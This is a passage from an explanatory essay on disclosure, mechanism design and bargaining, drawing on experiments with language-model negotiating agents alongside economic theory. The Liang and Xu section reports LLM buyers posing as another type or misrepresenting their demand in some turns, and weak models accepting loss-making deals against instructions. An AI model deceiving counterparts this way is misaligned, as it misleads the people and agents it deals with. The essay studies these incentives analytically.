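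Full disclosure did the most harm in markets where even the least valuable efficient trade offered a large gain. Nine models completed fewer trades in those markets, while several completed more when that gain was small. Total gains were also lower under full disclosure in all six pairings of different models, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Three of those pairings included Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from full disclosure when it traded with copies of itself.

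### When detail helps

Exact values became much more useful when good trades were harder to find. Erdogan and colleagues extended some of the trading markets to ten resources. With two resources, agents could get the maximum by exchanging everything they had in abundance. With ten resources, doing this gave 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some of those transfers reduced the total. Full disclosure led to better proposals than coarse disclosure for all ten models, and to higher total gains for nine, with GPT-6 Sol almost unchanged. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full disclosure in the two-resource markets, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

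Agents can also learn about each other by talking. Raising the message limit from two to twelve in two-resource trades increased GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they started with full information. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern. This test used only six markets, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

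#### Giving the details to a mediator

Another option is to give the exact values to an agent with a different objective. Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a mediator and instructed it to maximise the other two agents' total gains. The mediator proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. Erdogan and colleagues tested four models on 30 markets, then had the same models negotiate directly in those markets.

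In direct negotiation, all four models achieved higher total gains with coarse disclosure than with full disclosure. With a mediator, full disclosure was best, and total gains came close to the maximum. But when the mediator had less information, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other's offers, while the mediator had to propose a trade from what it knew at the start.

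The mediator differed from the negotiators in its objective, prompt and rules of communication as well as in what it knew, so the experiment can't show how much each of these mattered. The experimenters also supplied the true values. A real mediator would usually have to ask the agents, who may have reasons to misreport. (The next section covers rules that encourage honest reports, and a theorem on when private information makes efficient trade impossible.)

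#### How far do these results apply?

The agents' demands partly reflect their instructions. Under the trading prompt, each agent's sole objective was to get as much as possible for itself, and it was not to accept an offer merely because it would benefit. When given exact values, it was also to calculate the other agent's gain from each serious option. An agent whose owner cared more about reaching a deal might use the same information differently.

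The markets were also unusually simple. Erdogan and colleagues chose them for particular features, gave every agent fixed and known preferences, and set all the models to low reasoning effort. Their confidence intervals account for differences between markets, but not for how much a model's answers would vary if it played the same market again. Small differences between models may therefore disappear in repeat runs, though the large losses in auctions seem harder to dismiss.

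### When only the supplier knows more

In the main experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, both sides had the same level of information about each other. The bargaining test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* was smaller and gave extra information only to the supplier. The supplier knew its production cost, *c*, and the purchaser knew the most it could pay, *m*. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a price, and the supplier proposed first in each.

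The researchers used two sets of figures, *m* = 120 with *c* = 40 and *m* = 150 with *c* = 70. They gave the supplier four levels of information about the purchaser. At the lowest level, the supplier knew only its own cost. At the second, it had a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. At the third, it knew for certain that the need was urgent and that no other supplier existed, and at the highest it also knew *m*.

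The researchers measured the supplier's share of the available gain, (*p* − *c*)/(*m* − *c*), where *p* is the agreed price. The share was highest when the supplier knew *m*, reaching 0.56 in the first set (a price of about 85) and 0.68 in the second (about 124). The researchers call this exploitation, but 0.56 is only slightly more than an equal split of 0.5. A vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second.

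Erdogan and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave exact information to only one side of an auction. In all four models they tested, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only sellers had the exact figures, and a smaller share when only buyers did.

In the second set of figures, agreements almost disappeared when the supplier knew that the purchaser was desperate but didn't know its limit. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only three runs and the paper's chart of agreements doesn't show which group of runs had which level of information. But the result is plausible, since such a supplier has a reason to demand a high price but doesn't know how high the purchaser can go. If it is right, the purchaser did better when the supplier also knew its limit, because even at the highest price, about 124, it paid roughly 26 less than that limit, and without a deal it got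 nothing.

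## What rules make honest disclosure worth an agent's while?

Whoever sets the rules for how agents interact, such as a mediator, can ask them for their private information but has to give them a reason to answer honestly. Economists use the term *mechanism* for a set of rules that turns agents' messages into an outcome. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if each agent does best by reporting its private information truthfully when it expects the others to do the same.

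### One compute slot, three agents

Suppose a data centre has one open slot on its machines. Three agents value it at 8, 5 and 3, and each knows only its own value. If the operator gives the slot at no charge to whoever reports the highest value, all three will report enormous numbers. If the winner has to pay what it reported, the agent with 8 will report less than 8, because an honest report would leave it with no gain. If it reports too low a value, the slot goes to the agent with 5.

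Under a *second-price* rule, the agent with the highest report wins and pays the second-highest report. If all three are honest, the agent that values the slot at 8 gets it for 5 and gains 3. The table shows what each agent gains if it reports a different value while the other two are honest.

| True value | Honest report | Reports 4 | Reports 6 | Reports 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
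| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

An agent's report affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does. Misreporting changes the result only if another agent's report lies between the agent's true value and the value it reports. If the agent overstated, it then wins but pays more than the slot is worth to it. If it understated, it misses a slot it could have had for less than its value. This is true whatever the others report, so no agent has to guess their values or trust them to be honest.

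The rule doesn't protect the operator against agents that collude. If the agent with 8 pays the agent with 5 to report 0, the price falls from 5 to 3, and the two agents can share the 2 they save. The agent with 5 has no reason to break this deal, because it would lose the slot with an honest report anyway. The operator can also cheat by entering a report of 7 under an invented name and charging the winner 7.

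### Why honest mechanisms are enough

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain that any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an incentive-compatible counterpart that yields the same outcomes from honest reports. Because of this *revelation principle*, a designer can't achieve more with a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of offers with some bluffing, than by asking for the truth under such rules.

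A mediator can make honesty an equilibrium by asking each agent in confidence for its private information, working out what that agent would have done in the original equilibrium, and doing it on the agent's behalf. Suppose three agents bid for a slot, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, each agent bids two-thirds of its value, so if an agent told the mediator its value was 8, the mediator would bid 5.33 for it. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if its value were different, so its original strategy would not have been an equilibrium strategy.

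The principle is most useful for proving limits. To show that no procedure can achieve some result, a designer only has to rule out procedures in which the agents report honestly. The principle is less helpful for building a procedure, because the mediator must keep the reports confidential and stick to its announced rule. Honest reporting may also be only one of several equilibria, and the agents may lie in others.

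### When both sides have a secret

The slot's operator had no private information of its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a seller and a buyer who each know their own value for an object but not the other's. They assumed that the two values are independent, every value within each trader's range has positive probability density, and the two ranges overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral and value money separately from the object.

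Under these conditions, no mechanism can meet all four of the following requirements. Honest reporting must be an equilibrium. Each trader, knowing its own value, must expect not to lose by taking part. No outsider may add money. The object must change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Applying second-price reasoning to both traders shows the difficulty. To keep each trader's report from affecting its own price, the buyer would have to pay the seller's value and the seller would have to receive the buyer's. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.6, and someone else has to supply the other 0.3. When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that every mechanism meeting the other three requirements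 needs at least this large a subsidy.

The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value were always below 0.4 and the buyer's always above 0.6, they could trade at a fixed price of 0.5 every time. Gaps between the possible values can also make efficient trade possible. In an example from the paper, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and every worthwhile trade happens at a price of 2 that either may refuse. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes that the theorem also assumes an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader however much money the trader has. Without that assumption, efficient trade is possible in some natural examples.

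### The best that two traders can do

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game of this kind. The seller and buyer each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose again that each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

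A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore bids 0.483. A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and they trade at 0.467. A seller with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.517, so they don't trade, although a deal would have created a gain of 0.2.

The buyer wouldn't gain by bidding slightly more. Bidding another 0.01 would add a 1.5% chance of a trade worth about 0.117 to the buyer, but the buyer would lose as much by paying 0.005 more in the 35% of cases where it would have traded anyway.

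The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This happens for 28% of pairs, although half of all pairs could trade profitably. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the traders still average a gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game can produce a higher average gain in this case without a subsidy.

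They also give an honest counterpart, in which a mediator asks for both values, refuses the trade unless *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, and otherwise sets the price at (*c* + *v* + 0.5)/3. Both traders now tell the truth, but they miss the same trades as before. The mediator must also turn down some trades that it knows are worthwhile. If it let traders with values of 0.4 and 0.6 go ahead, later traders would have a reason to misreport. An AI mediator told to maximise total gains in each case would have a reason to make such an exception whenever one of these trades came up.

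### Why parties with a deal available still fight

Unlike a failed sale, which leaves both traders where they started, a failed negotiation between states can lead to war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states would fight when fighting harms both and some settlement would leave both better off.

In his example, two parties have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and $100 is not enough to give both that much. With these costs, no split can satisfy both if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

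Fearon argues that such a disagreement doesn't explain war by itself. Rational states know there is only one true probability of victory, and they could compare what they know. The explanation must include what stops them, which is often that each gains by misrepresenting its strength. A state with a 30% chance of winning would accept anything above $10, but if it can convince its opponent that its chance is 50%, it can hold out for more than $30. A strong state may also hide its strength. Fearon quotes a historian who suggests that the Japanese army's secrecy may have led many Russians to underestimate it before the war of 1904. The same reasoning appears in research on why litigants go to trial instead of settling.

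If inspectors could show both sides that their chances are even, any split between $30 and $70 would again be better than war. But a state may refuse an inspection that would expose a weak point. The conditional disclosure devices described earlier are meant to solve this problem. Verification also doesn't address Fearon's other main cause of war, that a state may be unable to commit to a settlement. Proof of a rising power's strength today doesn't show that it will keep to today's terms once it is stronger.

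### Language models with private demand information

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents in which only the buyer had private information. The seller could produce an item for 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. The buyer knew whether demand would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, while the seller thought the two equally likely. The buyer and seller took turns making offers and sending messages for up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Since both knew that a profitable deal existed, the two-sided limit above didn't apply.

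In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. They agreed 98.9% of the time and, before accounting for delay, captured 95.4% of the possible combined profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. Delay cost them 21% to 34% of the possible profit, depending on how patient the agents were.

That loss depends heavily on the discount rate the experimenters chose. Under the instructions, each agent lost 10% to 60% of its payoff for every extra round, although a real round between language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test, and the number of extra rounds is a more reliable result than the lost payoff.

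The buyer's private knowledge of demand doesn't fully explain the delay either. Buyers who made the first offer largely revealed their type, asking for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Reaching agreement still took as long as when the seller went first, because the two sides kept haggling over the price. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two demand levels. In the benchmark, the seller instead makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, so the response reveals the buyer's type.

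#### Which buyers hide their type?

A high-demand buyer has an incentive to look like a low-demand one, because a seller who knows there is more profit to share will ask for more. A low-demand buyer has the opposite incentive. Liang and Xu had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label each buyer's strategy from its messages and private reasoning, and separately label what the messages disclosed.

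| Average share of a buyer's turns | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy: show its true type | 21.9% | 64.7% |
| Strategy: pose as the other type | 13.8% | 1.3% |
| Message: reveals its type truthfully | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Message: misrepresents its type | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Message: avoids the subject | 47.8% | 46.5% |

The differences in strategy match the incentives. Buyers rarely deceived sellers openly, though, and were much more likely to avoid the subject. Both types of buyer avoided it about equally often, so a seller could learn almost nothing from silence alone.

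The most capable models posed as the other type in 11.1% of turns, and the weakest in 4.5%. The theory predicts that high-demand buyers will pose most when delay is especially harmful to them, but they did so in 9.2% of turns in that condition and in 17.8% when both sides were patient. A single language model labelled the turns, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the exact percentages.

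When the researchers removed messages and left only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell only slightly, to 96.4%, and negotiations took 3.15 rounds.

The prompts told both agents how patient each was, and an agent's owner could gain by giving a false figure. When a seller actually lost 30% of its payoff with each round of delay, seven of the nine models did better on average if the prompts put the loss at 10%. For buyers, the most profitable figure varied by model. A protocol that simply asks agents how urgent their needs are would therefore invite misreporting.

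Second, the theory assumes that agents refuse deals in which they expect to lose money. In the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended with one side accepting such a deal, despite instructions not to. The rate was 0.6% in the middle group and zero in the strongest. Agents that can't recognise a loss need an automatic check on their deals before any incentive scheme can work as intended.

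### Mediators and payments

In the merging example, a mediator that only collected reports would achieve nothing, because both types of car want the gap and would report "hurried". Suppose the mediator instead charges a merging car 1.5 for the gap and gives the money to the highway car. A hurried car pays, because it ends up with 0.5 instead of −9. A patient car would also end up with 0.5, but it gets 1 by merging behind, so it tells the truth. The highway car gets 2.5 for yielding to a hurried car and averages 2.95, slightly more than the 2.8 it would get if it could recognise each type. Accelerating hard also separates the types, but it uses up fuel and wears the tyres, whereas the fee passes from one car to the other.

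The fee works only if agents value money similarly. If wealthy owners hardly notice a fee of 1.5, their cars will pay it even when they aren't in a hurry, and the gap will go to wealthy owners rather than to those who need it soonest.

Mediators that recommend actions also have to prevent agents from lying and then disobeying. Suppose a platform collects information about demand from competing firms and recommends prices. A firm could exaggerate its own demand so that the platform tells the other firms to charge more, then charge less than its own recommended price. Bonatti and colleagues call this a double deviation. In their model, the platform can use a firm's report to guide the firm's rivals only if the fee it charges that firm depends on the report. Without such fees, the platform can pass on only what it knows about the market as a whole.

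A mediator may also have its own interests. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, when the traders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a broker that maximises its own profit allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. This cuts the total gain to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker keeps half of that. A mediator may also serve its members by helping them collude against their customers, which is the danger with shared pricing software.

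### Penalties for false claims

A designer can also let agents talk freely and punish the lies it finds. Lying doesn't pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from the lie:

*probability of detection* × *penalty* ≥ *gain from lying*

A patient car gains 1 by passing as hurried. If inspectors check one flash in ten and always recognise a false one, the penalty must be at least 10 to deter this. If they recognise only 80% of the false flashes they check, it must be at least 12.5. Once the penalty is high enough, flashing becomes a reliable signal, hurried cars get their full payoff of 2, the highway car averages 2.8, and nobody is fined. Mistakes about honest cars do little harm here. If inspectors wrongly fined 5% of the hurried cars they checked, each hurried car would lose about 0.06 on average, compared with the 11 it gains when the other car yields.

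Penalties suit claims about facts better than claims about goals, because inspectors need something to check. A dispatch record can show that an ambulance had a call, but there may be no record of why an ordinary driver was in a hurry. Penalties also leave agents free to mislead by omission, as language models did in the experiment with a disclosure requirement.

The operator must also be able to collect the fine. If a car can lose at most 2, inspectors have to detect at least half of all false flashes. A driver facing a fine of 10 has a reason to offer an inspector any bribe below that amount. If the fines deter lying, inspectors who never find a lie will look like a waste of money. But if the operator stops paying for inspections and the drivers find out, lying becomes profitable again, so the operator has to commit to continuing them even when they seldom find anything.

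### Reputation and cheap identities

Reputation can replace fines if agents meet often enough. Suppose a car is hurried on one trip in ten, and highway cars stop believing its flashes once they discover a lie. Being believed is worth 11 to the car when it is hurried, or an average of 1.1 per trip. A lie on a patient trip gains 1 now but puts that future benefit at risk. If highway cars always discover the lie, the car does better by being honest as long as, after each trip, it has at least a 48% chance of making another among drivers who know its record. If they discover only one lie in ten, that chance has to be at least 90%. Fearon similarly notes that reputations can change his conclusions about states if similar disputes recur often enough.

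In the reputation models discussed earlier, an agent may behave well only until the end of the relationship is near. Punishing a known liar can also hurt the punisher. If the car really is hurried the next time it flashes, the highway car that ignores it gets −9 too.

None of this works if a car can register under a new name after each lie. An operator can charge for registration, and a fee of at least 1 would cancel the gain from a single lie. The operator could also have highway cars ignore flashes from any car without a record. Both measures hurt honest newcomers, and the second could cause crashes when those newcomers are in a hurry.

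False identities can also defeat a mechanism that otherwise rewards honest reporting. Suppose the data centre has two slots. One agent needs both for a job worth 10, another needs both for a job worth 8, and a single slot is useless to either. The operator extends the second-price rule by choosing the allocation with the highest total reported value and charging each winner the value the others lose because of its presence. If the agents are honest, the first gets both slots and pays 8.

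Now suppose the second agent registers as two agents, each claiming that one slot is worth 10 to it. The claims add up to 20, so they win. If either were absent, the best total for the others would be 10, the same as they get when it is present, so each pays nothing. The second agent gets both slots free, and the more valuable job doesn't run. No single agent could gain by lying under its own name, so the rule fails only because the operator can't tell that the two winners are the same agent. Software is easy to copy, so an operator that allocates resources this way needs to know who owns each agent.

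### Revealing less

A designer can also limit what agents learn about each other, for example by having them report broad categories instead of exact figures. As earlier sections showed, broad categories can be credible when exact figures aren't, and they can curb excessive demands, though they may also hide the best trades.

Coarse disclosure is hard to enforce if agents have their own proof. If a marketplace labels machines only "above average" or "below average", sellers with the best machines in each group have a reason to show their certificates, and the labels unravel just as silence did. The marketplace can ban private certificates, but sellers will have a reason to evade the ban. The labels are more stable when sellers within a group gain nothing by standing out, as with the seller who profited only from a bundle.

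Alternatively, a mediator can collect exact figures and give each agent only a recommendation. In the model by Bonatti and colleagues, fixed formulas that combine the state of the market with all the firms' reports can produce the recommendations that maximise the firms' profits. Each firm sees only one number, so it can't work out every figure used to calculate that number. This protects the firms from one another, but they still have to trust the mediator with everything they report.
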